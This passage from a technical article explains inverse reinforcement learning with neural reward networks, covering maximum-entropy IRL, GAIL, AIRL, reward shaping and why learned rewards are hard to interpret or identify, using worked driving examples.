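# Inverse reinforcement learning with neural reward models and why the learned rewards are hard to inspect or verify

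## Inverse reinforcement learning and why rewards became neural networks

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function, a rule scoring how good each situation is, from recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Roboticists use IRL when a task is easier to demonstrate than to write down. Economists use a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice, to infer what people value from what they choose. Early IRL methods returned a short list of weights that a person could read. Since about 2015 the reward has often been a neural network, which can express much more but cannot be read in that way.

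### States, policies and returns

For a driver crossing a city, the *state* is the road segment the car is on, and the *actions* are the turns available at the end of it. The *dynamics* determine how the state changes after an action. On a road map, a left turn from a given segment always leads to the same street, but in many problems the next state is partly random. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *reward function* R assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action. For a driver, the numbers are mostly negative because driving takes time, uses fuel and causes stress.

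What the driver tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of rewards along the way with later ones discounted:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as the same reward now. For trips that always end, γ can be 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

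Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the inverse problem as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". The observations usually come as *demonstrations*, recorded sequences of states and actions from the person or agent in question. A difficulty appears immediately, and it takes two lines to show:

A reward R explains a policy π* if no other policy has a higher expected return under R. If R = 0 everywhere, every policy has return 0, so R explains every policy.

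A reward of zero explains the careful driver, the drunk driver and the parked car equally well. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and they worked out exactly which rewards qualify when there are finitely many states. Jordan Alexander sets out the condition in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018): for every action a other than the one the policy picks,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The matrices P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy's action and under the alternative. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the expected return from each state for an agent that follows the policy, so the condition requires that no alternative action lead, on average, to states with higher returns. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this condition, as do many other rewards. Among these, Ng and Russell preferred one under which the observed action beats the next best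 by a wide margin and most states get no reward. This preference does not guarantee that the chosen reward is the one the driver had in mind.

### Rewards a person can read

With hundreds of thousands of road segments, a separate number for each would be hopeless to estimate. The standard way out was a *linear reward*:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The φs are *features*, named quantities that a person chose in advance, and the ws are weights that the algorithm learns. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this form and shows that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert even if it never recovers the expert's actual weights.

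Suppose the features are highway miles, local-road miles and left turns, with weights of −1, −2 and −0.5. The negative signs mean that the driver avoids all three. The ratios give the trade-offs, so one local-road mile is as bad as two highway miles, and a left turn is as bad as half a highway mile. Anyone who drives can read these weights and point out one that seems wrong.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) did this with real drivers. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, modelled the road network as more than 300,000 states, and described each segment by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. By fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, they could express the learned costs in seconds. The model also learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per segment,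 which discourages routes made up of many short roads. Such a reward is very easy to inspect, but the interpretation is only as good as the feature list. If the drivers were avoiding potholes, and potholes were not among the 22 features, that preference would have distorted the weights on other features.

The same paper changed how the weights are found. Real drivers are inconsistent, and a method that assumes perfect optimality has trouble with a driver who takes the worse road on Tuesdays. Ziebart and colleagues instead treated each path τ as a random draw whose probability grows exponentially with its total reward:

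P(τ | w) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w)

where f(τ) is the sum of the features along the path and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Among all the distributions that reproduce the average feature counts in the demonstrations, this one has the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds no further preference between paths. Hence the name, maximum-entropy IRL. Learning is then ordinary maximum likelihood: find the w under which the recorded trips are most probable.

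Suppose one route to work has 6 highway miles and 1 left turn, and the other has 4 local miles and 3 left turns. Under the weights above, their rewards are −6.5 and −9.5, so the model makes the highway route about 20 (e³) times as likely as the local one and gives it a probability of 95%. Suppose also that the driver takes the highway on 8 mornings out of 10. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed average of each feature minus the average the model predicts. The driver averages 4.8 highway miles per trip and the model predicts 5.7, so the weight on highway miles goes down. The driver averages 0.8 local miles against a predicted 0.2, so the weight on local miles goes up. The updates stop when the predicted and observed averages match. In this example, that happens when the gap between the two rewards has shrunk from 3 to about 1.4.

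This also rules out the zero reward. With all weights at zero, both routes are equally likely, which makes the driver's choices over the ten mornings about seven times less probable than under the fitted weights. Other rewards remain possible because a single gap of 1.4 does not determine three separate weights.

On 7,403 held-out trips, the taxi model's predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The original formula is exact only for deterministic dynamics, so Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation when outcomes were partly random. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles randomness properly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation of IRL at that time.

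### Why networks replaced the weights

Someone has to come up with the features. This is manageable for road maps because highway departments have already sorted roads into types. For other tasks, the features can be strange, such as the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow in one table-tennis study. Even a good list of features fails if the reward depends on how they combine.

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) uses a toy problem, Binaryworld, to make the second point. Every cell of a grid is red or blue, and a cell's features are the nine colours in the 3×3 block around it. The true reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A weighted sum of these features changes by the same amount each time a given cell turns blue, so no weights can reproduce this reward.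 An earlier method that built its own features out of logical "and" statements would have needed 512 of them, one for every possible block. A network with two hidden layers recovered the pattern with high accuracy from 128 demonstrations.

The change to the algorithm was small. The maximum-entropy gradient already depends on the difference between how often the expert visits each state and how often the model predicts a visit. Wulfmeier and colleagues backpropagated that difference through the network as an error signal, as in ordinary network training. The old linear method is the special case of a network with a single layer. They also gave the network the raw map, without precomputed distances, and it learned its own spatial features, but it needed more demonstrations to do so. Even on an easier benchmark with the features supplied, the network had needed more examples than a rival method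 using Gaussian processes (a statistical technique for fitting smooth functions). Wulfmeier and colleagues expected this to stop mattering once robots gathered their own data.

Their method still needed a known model of the dynamics, because it solved the whole planning problem again after every update. Nobody has such a model for a robot arm pouring almonds into a cup. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) removed this requirement by estimating Z from samples. The robot makes a few attempts with its current controller. The algorithm adjusts the network to assign lower cost (negative reward) to the human demonstrations than to those attempts, then improves the controller to reduce the new cost, and repeats. As the controller improves, more of its attempts fall in the low-cost region, which matters most for estimating Z.

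Finn and colleagues tested the method on a real robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. The robot succeeded at the pouring task 84.7% of the time with the network cost, and never with a simpler cost that lacked the hidden layers. A cost they wrote by hand for a second task, placing a plate in a dish rack, produced a motion so aggressive that it cracked a plate.

The experiment is good evidence that some tasks need a more expressive reward than linear methods offered. But a more flexible function can fit the same demonstrations in more ways, which makes the old degeneracy worse, so Finn and colleagues had to add penalties that forced the cost to change smoothly over time and to fall steadily along each demonstration. When they tried to learn a cost function directly from camera pixels, they found the problem "too underdetermined to succeed". The pouring robot did use a camera, but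 a separate network first reduced the images to a few feature points.

Two adversarial methods followed, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning, 2016) and AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, 2018). Both train a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Reward functions also grew larger. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, a route-preference function for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million trips. Ziebart and colleagues had solved the same problem with 22 features. The newer function improved route quality by 16 to 24%, but it has too many parameters for a person to read.

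### Why anyone wants the reward

A robot could learn to pour almonds by copying an expert's actions directly. Ng and Russell argued for learning the reward instead because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

In the taxi model, the reward is much more succinct than the policy. A policy for Pittsburgh has to specify a turn at each of 300,000 segments for every destination, while the reward is a couple of dozen numbers that work for all destinations. The reward's more valuable property is that it transfers to new conditions. If a bridge closes, the old policy still sends cars toward it, but the old weights can be used with the new map to find a new route. Economists use the same reasoning to predict the effect of an untried public policy. Rawat and Rust cite Danish car taxes, which have been high for so long that there is little history of lower ones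 to learn from. Researchers estimated what car buyers value under the existing tax, then computed what the same buyers would do under other taxes.

All this assumes that the learned reward is close enough to the right one, and an early result from guided cost learning showed that it may not be. Finn and colleagues took the cost learned for the pouring task and, without further cost learning, used it to train new controllers for new cup positions. Success fell from 84.7% to 34%, though on the dish rack task it stayed at 100%. They concluded that on complex tasks the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and noted that one can always keep the policy and discard the cost. That is a sensible way to get a working robot, but it gives up the cost, which was supposed to transfer to new situations.

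Another reason to recover the reward is oversight. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue that rewards may be easier to understand than policies, and borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can predict where you will end up but none of the turns, because the goal is simpler than the route. Michaud and colleagues expect this difference to grow, because more capable agents will have more intricate policies while the complexity of what humans want will stay constant or rise only slowly. If so, inspecting an agent's reward should have a growing advantage over studying its behaviour as a way to find mistakes in what it has learned to pursue.

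The argument depends on that assumption about human objectives, which Michaud and colleagues state as an expectation and do not measure. It seems plausible for a fixed task but is less obvious when more capable agents also get broader tasks. "Get to the airport" is a short objective partly because driver and passenger share many unspoken conditions about pedestrians, speed and the price of petrol. A reward for an agent that doesn't share those conditions would have to include them. Michaud and colleagues accept that human objectives are too complicated to write out by hand; they claim only that one side grows faster than the other.

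A second assumption, which matters more for neural rewards, is that the learned function is roughly as simple as the objective it represents. The fitting procedure doesn't guarantee this. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the policy's own action probabilities, used as the reward, will always fit the behaviour perfectly, but that reward is exactly as complicated as the policy. A trained network's complexity could fall anywhere between that of the policy and that of the 22-feature taxi model, and we can't tell where from the network's size alone.

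### The three charges

In *GRACE*, an Apple paper that first appeared in October 2025, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) describe deep-network rewards, such as those in AIRL, as effective but "typically opaque black boxes, making them difficult to interpret or verify". They add that IRL methods tend to need a great deal of data and "can lead to inaccurate rewards". They are promoting an alternative in which a language model writes the reward as a Python program, so one would expect them to state these criticisms firmly.

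Of the three criticisms, only opacity is specific to neural networks, and it doesn't apply to the taxi weights. Sapora and colleagues say that IRL methods in general need a lot of data and are inaccurate, citing one earlier paper of their own. Both criticisms would also apply to a linear reward learned from too few trips.

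## What the network trained by GAIL or AIRL represents

The weights of a linear reward describe the expert, and their meaning doesn't depend on which learner is imitating that expert. The output of GAIL's network has no such fixed meaning because it depends on the learner as much as on the expert. AIRL uses nearly the same training procedure, but its network is structured so that one can extract a function that describes the expert.

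### The GAIL training loop

Many IRL algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) objected to the amount of computation this requires. Researchers often judged an IRL method by how well the final policy imitated the expert, and a cost function doesn't directly specify which actions to take. If imitation is the goal, Ho and Ermon asked, "why, then, must we learn a cost function"?

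Their answer borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a technique for producing realistic images. One network generates images, a second network classifies images as real or generated, and the two train against each other until the classifier does no better than chance. In GAIL, the policy takes the place of the image generator. The classifier, or *discriminator*, receives a state and an action and outputs D(s, a), its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the learner and not from the expert. Training repeats four steps:

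1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, so that D goes up on the learner's pairs and down on the expert's.
3. Treat log D(s, a) as the cost of each pair, and take one reinforcement learning step that lowers the policy's expected total cost.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

Since D lies between 0 and 1, log D is always negative, and it is most negative for pairs that look like the expert's. Lowering the cost therefore moves the policy toward expert-like behaviour. The policy step uses an algorithm called trust region policy optimization, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. Both updates work on a single expression, which the discriminator pushes up and the policy pushes down:

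min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

E_π is an average over the learner's behaviour, and E_πE is an average over the expert's. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and λ sets how much that randomness counts. Ho and Ermon left out the entropy term (λ = 0) on every task except a simulated reaching arm.

They tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. The humanoid performed as well as its expert at every dataset size they tried. They had trained each task's expert on a known cost function, so they could have compared log D with that function. But as *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out, they were interested only in the policy and did not analyze the learned reward.

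### Why matching visits is enough

Ho and Ermon had a mathematical reason for not caring about the cost. It rests on the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) multiply the sum by 1 − γ, so the entries add up to 1 and can be read as shares of the agent's time. The numbers below follow that convention.

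The expected total cost of a policy is, up to that constant factor, the sum of ρ_π(s, a)c(s, a) over all state-action pairs. So two policies with the same occupancy measure do equally well under every cost function, including the expert's true one. Bergerault and colleagues prove that two such policies must choose each action with the same probability in every state they visit, though they may differ in states that neither reaches.

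Now consider the full IRL procedure. First, IRL looks for a cost function under which the expert does better than any other policy. Then reinforcement learning finds the best policy for that cost. Ho and Ermon proved that if the search allows any cost function at all, the policy that comes out at the end has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. If the search penalises some cost functions, through a penalty ψ, the result is a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's:

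RL(IRL_ψ(π_E)) = the policy π that minimises −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E)

The function ψ*, which follows from ψ, determines what counts as close.

The proof treats costs as prices. Suppose the learner has to visit every pair exactly as often as the expert does, while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a price c(s, a) to each requirement and work with

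−H(ρ) + Σ c(s, a)(ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)).

The cost of a state-action pair rises when the learner visits it more often than the expert does and falls when the learner visits it less often. The final costs make up the cost function that IRL would have returned. Someone who wants only the policy can match the expert's visit frequencies directly, without recovering the cost function.

Matching the demonstrations exactly would work poorly in practice, because a few dozen demonstrations leave most state–action pairs unrecorded, and the learner could never visit those pairs. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty for which ψ* becomes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows smoothly as they separate. Up to a constant, this divergence equals the score of the best possible classifier for telling the two distributions apart, so GAIL can measure it with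 a discriminator.

Abbeel and Ng's linear method fits the same formula with a much stricter penalty, which allows only costs that are weighted sums of the chosen features. The learner then has to match only the expert's feature averages. If the features leave out something the expert cares about, the learner can match those averages and still behave differently from the expert. GAIL's penalty allows any cost that is negative everywhere, which removes this limitation but also means the cost no longer has a readable weight for each feature.

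### The discriminator in numbers

For a given learner, the best possible discriminator has a simple formula:

D*(s, a) = ρ_learner(s, a) / (ρ_learner(s, a) + ρ_expert(s, a))

Suppose an expert driver takes the highway 0.30 of the time, and the learner so far only 0.10. Then D is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30) = 0.25, and the cost is log 0.25 ≈ −1.39. The table adds two other pairs so that the shares sum to 1.

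| Pair | Expert | Learner | D | Cost now | Cost once the learner matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highway | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| Take the back streets | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.75 | −0.29 | −0.69 |
| Follow the main road | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The highway has the lowest cost, so the policy shifts toward it. When the learner's share reaches 0.30, D is 0.5 and the cost is −0.69, the same as for everything else. The expert and the demonstrations have not changed, but the "reward" for taking the highway has halved. If the learner overshoots to 0.50, D rises to 0.625 and the cost to −0.47, so the policy now shifts away from the highway.

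The number is a comparison between the expert and the current learner. It is low where the learner goes less often than the expert and high where it goes more often. Halfway through training, the highway can have the lowest cost because the learner hasn't yet caught up with the expert there, even though the expert in the table follows the main road twice as often as the highway. Someone who inspected the network at that point might wrongly conclude that the expert likes highways best.

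After successful training, the network contains even less information about the reward. Its cost is −0.69 everywhere, so it ranks no action above any other. For trips of a fixed length, this is equivalent to a zero reward, because it shifts every trip's total by the same constant.

In practice, training stops before this point, so the discriminator won't output exactly 0.5. Its deviations from 0.5 come from the learner's remaining mistakes and from errors in the network. For pairs that neither the expert nor the learner visits, the formula gives 0/0, and the output depends on how the network extrapolates. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, identify these regions as especially hard to estimate. A reward would be most useful there because the demonstrations give no guidance.

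The entropy term makes a small exception when λ is above zero. A constant cost would then leave the policy choosing at random, so training settles slightly short of matching the expert, where small differences in log D keep the policy from becoming random. These differences carry information about the expert. For the driver who picks the highway 8 times out of 10, the maximum-entropy model gave a reward gap of about 1.4, and solving GAIL's objective for the same choice gives a cost gap of about λ times 1.4. With the λ of 0.001 that Ho and Ermon used for the reaching arm, the gap is 0.0014, which would be very hard to distinguish from the ordinary errors of a trained classifier.

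Comparing published GAIL rewards also requires checking how each paper defines D. Many later papers reverse it, so that D estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes two common rewards under this reversed convention: log D, which is never positive, and −log(1 − D), which is never negative and corresponds to Ho and Ermon's original. Before the learner catches up, the highway in the table gets −0.29 from the first formula and 1.39 from the second. Both formulas rank pairs by the ratio of expert to learner visits, but their values change differently with that ratio. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) plotted the log D version and found that it only discourages the learner from visiting pairs more than the expert does. It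 levels off near zero for pairs the learner visits much less than the expert does, where −log(1 − D) gives its largest rewards.

### Is GAIL inverse reinforcement learning?

Researchers disagree about whether GAIL is an IRL method. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, list it among the IRL methods that need no model of the dynamics, and Ghasemipour and colleagues also treat it as an IRL method. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), who introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that GAIL is "not an IRL algorithm that seeks to recover reward functions" and that its discriminator is "unsuitable as a reward", because at the optimum it outputs 0.5 for every state and action. *f-IRL* (2020) criticizes GAIL on the same grounds, along with two related methods that match occupancy measures using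 other divergences.

These papers do not disagree about the mathematics. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) says in one sentence that GAIL "implicitly returns a reward function" and that an optimal discriminator D outputs 0.5 for both expert and learner. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), which builds on GAIL, acknowledges that its rewards may not correspond to a true reward but uses them to match occupancy measures.

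Whether GAIL counts as IRL depends on the definition. Traditionally, IRL meant finding a cost function under which the expert is uniquely optimal. Ho and Ermon suggested that it could also mean a procedure for producing a policy with the expert's occupancy measure. GAIL meets their definition but not the traditional one. Bergerault and colleagues avoid the problem by classifying imitation methods according to what they fit (the policy, the reward or the occupancy measure), and they put adversarial imitation in the last group.

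The definition of reward doesn't matter to a roboticist who only wants a working policy, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the reward to train a policy under new conditions or to check what the agent has learned to pursue. The traditional definition is the useful one for these purposes, and by that definition GAIL doesn't produce a reward. Even if GAIL's discriminator were perfectly readable, it would show only where the learner differs from the expert, so solving the black-box problem would not reveal a reward.

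### How AIRL extracts a reward

The idea behind AIRL's discriminator comes from *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016). The best discriminator depends on how likely the expert is to produce a given sample and how likely the learner is to produce it. A GAN's discriminator has to learn this whole comparison, because one usually can't compute the probability that an image generator assigns to an image. A policy gives the exact probability of any action, so one can insert the learner's probability as a known number and have the network estimate only the expert's. The network's best output then no longer depends on the learner.

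Finn and colleagues applied this to whole trajectories and showed that the result is mathematically equivalent to guided cost learning, the method behind the almond-pouring robot. They didn't run it. When Fu and colleagues did, it failed on three of four benchmark tasks, because a discriminator that judges whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy a poor signal. AIRL judges single pairs of state and action instead:

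D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here D is the probability that the pair came from the expert, the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention. The network computes f, and π(a|s) is the current policy's own probability for the action. The training loop is the same as GAIL's, except that the policy maximises the reward log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D gives

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

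So the policy receives f plus a bonus for actions it rarely takes. Their sum over a trajectory is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

If training succeeds, the policy equals the expert's and D is 0.5 everywhere, just as in GAIL. The reward that the policy trains on is flat too. *Braxlines* (2021) writes it out as log ρ_expert − log ρ_learner, which is zero once the two match. But D can only be 0.5 if exp f(s, a) equals π(a|s), and by now π is the expert's policy. Therefore

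f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s).

For the driver who takes the highway 8 times out of 10, f is log 0.8 = −0.22 for the highway and log 0.2 = −1.61 for the local road. The gap is 1.39, the same as in the maximum-entropy model. GAIL's cost would be −0.69 for both roads.

Under the maximum-entropy model, the expert picks each action with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and V(s) is the log of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all actions, a soft version of the best return available from s. Both include the bonus for randomness. Therefore log π_E equals Q − V, which is called the *advantage* of the action, and f converges to the expert's advantage function.

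Before training converges, f still depends on the learner. Arenz and Neumann show that with a perfect discriminator it equals

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_expert(s) / ρ_learner(s)),

where ρ(s) is the share of time spent in state s. If the learner reaches some state a third as often as the expert does, f is too high by log 3, or about 1.1, for every action there. The error disappears only when the learner's visits match the expert's. *RILe* (2024) makes a related criticism, that AIRL's reward remains "tightly coupled with the discriminator's learning process".

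Researchers also disagree about why AIRL works. Fu and colleagues justified it by showing that the discriminator's gradient equals the gradient of maximum causal entropy IRL. Arenz and Neumann object that the two are equal only after the algorithm has converged and the learner matches the demonstrations perfectly, so the equality can't show that training will reach that point. Gleave and Toyer prove a version of the result for the case where f is already an advantage function. They add that f isn't guaranteed to be one during training, and they regard the theorem as an intuition for why AIRL succeeds, not a proof that it converges.

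Arenz and Neumann explain that GAIL's cost compares the expert with one particular policy, so it can be misleading for a policy that changes a lot in a single update. In AIRL, by contrast, the −log π term changes along with the policy and penalises it for moving away from the version the discriminator was last trained on. They prove that, given a perfect discriminator, any policy that does better on AIRL's objective is also closer to the expert. After convergence, a new policy that maximises f together with the entropy bonus will match the expert in the training environment, as a good reward should ensure. They acknowledge that a perfect discriminator is a very strong assumption, but GAN theory makes it too.

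### Separating the reward from the shaping

In the training environment, then, f is a usable reward, but it is also the log-probability reward that Rawat and Rust warned about. A small example shows what is wrong with it. A driver at a junction can turn right onto the highway or left onto a local road, and both lead home. The true reward is −1 on the highway, −2.4 on the local road and 0 at the junction. With γ = 1, the maximum-entropy driver turns right 80% of the time.

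| Step | True reward | f (the advantage) |
|---|---|---|
| Junction, turn right onto the highway | 0 | −0.22 |
| Junction, turn left onto the local road | 0 | −1.62 |
| Highway, drive home | −1 | 0 |
| Local road, drive home | −2.4 | 0 |

f puts the whole penalty on the left turn and none on driving on the local road. This doesn't change the driver's behaviour as long as the roads stay the same. If the city swaps the exits, so that a right turn now leads to the local road, f still favours turning right, while the true reward favours turning left. Fu and colleagues call the advantage a "heavily entangled reward" because it mixes the driver's preferences with the layout of the roads.

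Their remedy is to build f out of two networks, g and h:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

where s' is the next state. The terms with h have the form of *potential shaping*, an addition to a reward that changes its values without changing the optimal policy. The intention is that h absorbs everything to do with where actions lead, and g keeps the reward.

In the junction example, both turns start from the same state and so share g(junction) and h(junction). The gap of 1.4 in f between the turns must therefore come from h, which is 1.4 higher for the highway than for the local road. On both roads, f is 0 and the next state is home, so g must also be 1.4 higher for the highway. This matches the difference between the true rewards, −1 and −2.4. The absolute values are not determined, since 0 and −1.4 would fit just as well.

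The same argument applies whenever the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, because the advantage is then r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Setting g = r and h = V reproduces this advantage exactly. Fu and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, g must equal the true reward up to a constant. When outcomes are partly random, the formula only estimates the advantage from a single outcome. Gleave and Toyer point out that there may then be no function of s and s' that equals the advantage, since two actions can lead to the same next state with different probabilities.

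The separation depends on g not receiving the action as input. If g receives both state and action, it can represent the entire advantage while h stays at zero, and the discriminator will score just as well. Fu and colleagues showed the difference on small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state had a reward. AIRL recovered the true reward when g received only the state, but returned a shaped advantage when g also received the action.

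Restricting AIRL's reward to depend only on the state can worsen imitation. With 50 demonstrations per task, the unrestricted version performed about as well as GAIL, scoring 1,239 against GAIL's 1,359 on a simulated four-legged robot and 1,840 against 1,643 on a running robot called Half-Cheetah. The state-only version scored only 892 on Half-Cheetah. The unrestricted version's results count against Ho and Ermon's view that learning a reward in order to imitate is less efficient. Fu and colleagues used the unrestricted version for these benchmarks because they did not plan to transfer the reward, so a good AIRL score on such a benchmark may come from a network that never separated the reward from the shaping.

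## Why different rewards can explain the same behaviour

A penalty for turning onto a slow road produces the same trips as a penalty for driving along it, which is why AIRL needs its shaping term. Many other changes to a reward also have no effect on behaviour, but some of them do affect it when the environment changes.

### Equivalent rewards

Two rewards are *equivalent* in an environment if the same policies are optimal under both. For an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model, and so sometimes chooses a worse action, they are equivalent if each action has the same probability under both. Even a simple change to a reward can produce one that is equivalent to the original under one definition but not the other.

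*Positive rescaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the dynamics, but it changes how a maximum-entropy driver behaves. Doubling the gap of 1.39 in return between the highway and the local road raises the highway's share from 80% to 94%. A learner can therefore infer the scale of the reward from such a driver's demonstrations, but only if it already knows how noisy the driver is. Otherwise it cannot distinguish strong preferences with a lot of noise from weak preferences with little noise.

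*Potential shaping* adds a term that depends on where the agent is and where it goes next:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. The agent collects the potential of a state on entering it and pays it back on leaving. Over n steps, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

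The sum telescopes because every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If γ is below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, so the return of every trajectory from s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀). No policy can affect the state it starts in, so the returns of all policies change by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also showed, as Fu and colleagues recount, that no other kind of addition to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the dynamics are unknown.

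When a task can end, Φ has to be zero in the final state. This is why adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour is best in a task that ends. In a task that goes on forever, it is harmless because it amounts to shaping with a constant Φ. For example, if every road earned the driver an extra 3 points, the driver would score more by driving in circles than by going home.

A third change moves reward between the states an action might lead to. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call this S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). Suppose a turn leads to a dry road or an icy one with equal probability, and the true reward is 0 either way. A reward of +10 for dry and −10 for icy also averages 0, so the two rewards can't be told apart from behaviour in this city. In a city where the road is dry 90% of the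 time, the second reward averages +8, while the true reward is still 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large. For any expected rewards assigned to the actions whose outcomes have changed, some reward function produces them and still fits the old demonstrations perfectly. Rewards of +125 and −125, for example, make the turn worth 100 in the drier city. If the chance of a dry road rises only to 51%, rewards of +5,000 and −5,000 give the same value. The result requires a reward that can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the turn has a single reward, which can't be redistributed across outcomes.

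| Change to the reward | Same optimal policy in the original environment? | Same optimal policy under all dynamics? | Can a noisy expert's demonstrations reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive rescaling | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the noise level is known |
| Potential shaping, based on the actual next state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Potential shaping, rewritten in terms of the action | Yes | No | No |
| Moving reward between successor states | Yes | No | No |

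### The three-state example

An example in the appendix to Fu and colleagues' paper shows why the two rows for potential shaping differ. The world has three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. From A and from B, the only action leads back to S. The true reward is +1 for returning from A, −1 for returning from B and 0 for everything else, with γ = 1. The best policy always takes action a from S, earning +1 per loop.

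Now apply the potential Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = −1:

| Step | True reward | Φ(next) − Φ(current) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A, by action a | 0 | 1 − 0 = +1 | +1 |
| S to B, by action b | 0 | −1 − 0 = −1 | −1 |
| A back to S | +1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| B back to S | −1 | 0 − (−1) = +1 | 0 |

A loop through A still earns +1 in total, and a loop through B still earns −1. A learner that stores one number for each state-action pair would record +1 for a in S, −1 for b in S, and 0 for every other pair.

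Suppose the two actions then swap effects, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. Under the true reward, the agent should switch to b. The recorded reward still gives +1 for a, so the agent takes a, arrives at B, returns and repeats the loop indefinitely. Each loop earns +1 under the recorded reward and −1 under the true reward.

The failure comes from replacing the next state with the action that used to lead there. That replacement is exact while the dynamics stay fixed, so the demonstrations can't reveal the problem. The potential alone didn't cause the failure, because the telescoping sum doesn't depend on the dynamics and still holds after the swap. If the learner had recorded +1 for *arriving at A* and −1 for *arriving at B*, then b would have earned the +1 after the swap and the agent would have gone to the right place.

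### What unlimited demonstrations can identify

It would be natural to hope that more demonstrations settle the question. They don't. *Partial identifiability* means that even unlimited data narrow the reward only to a set of candidates. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole set for an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then reproduces the expert's policy π and makes v(s) the value of each state:

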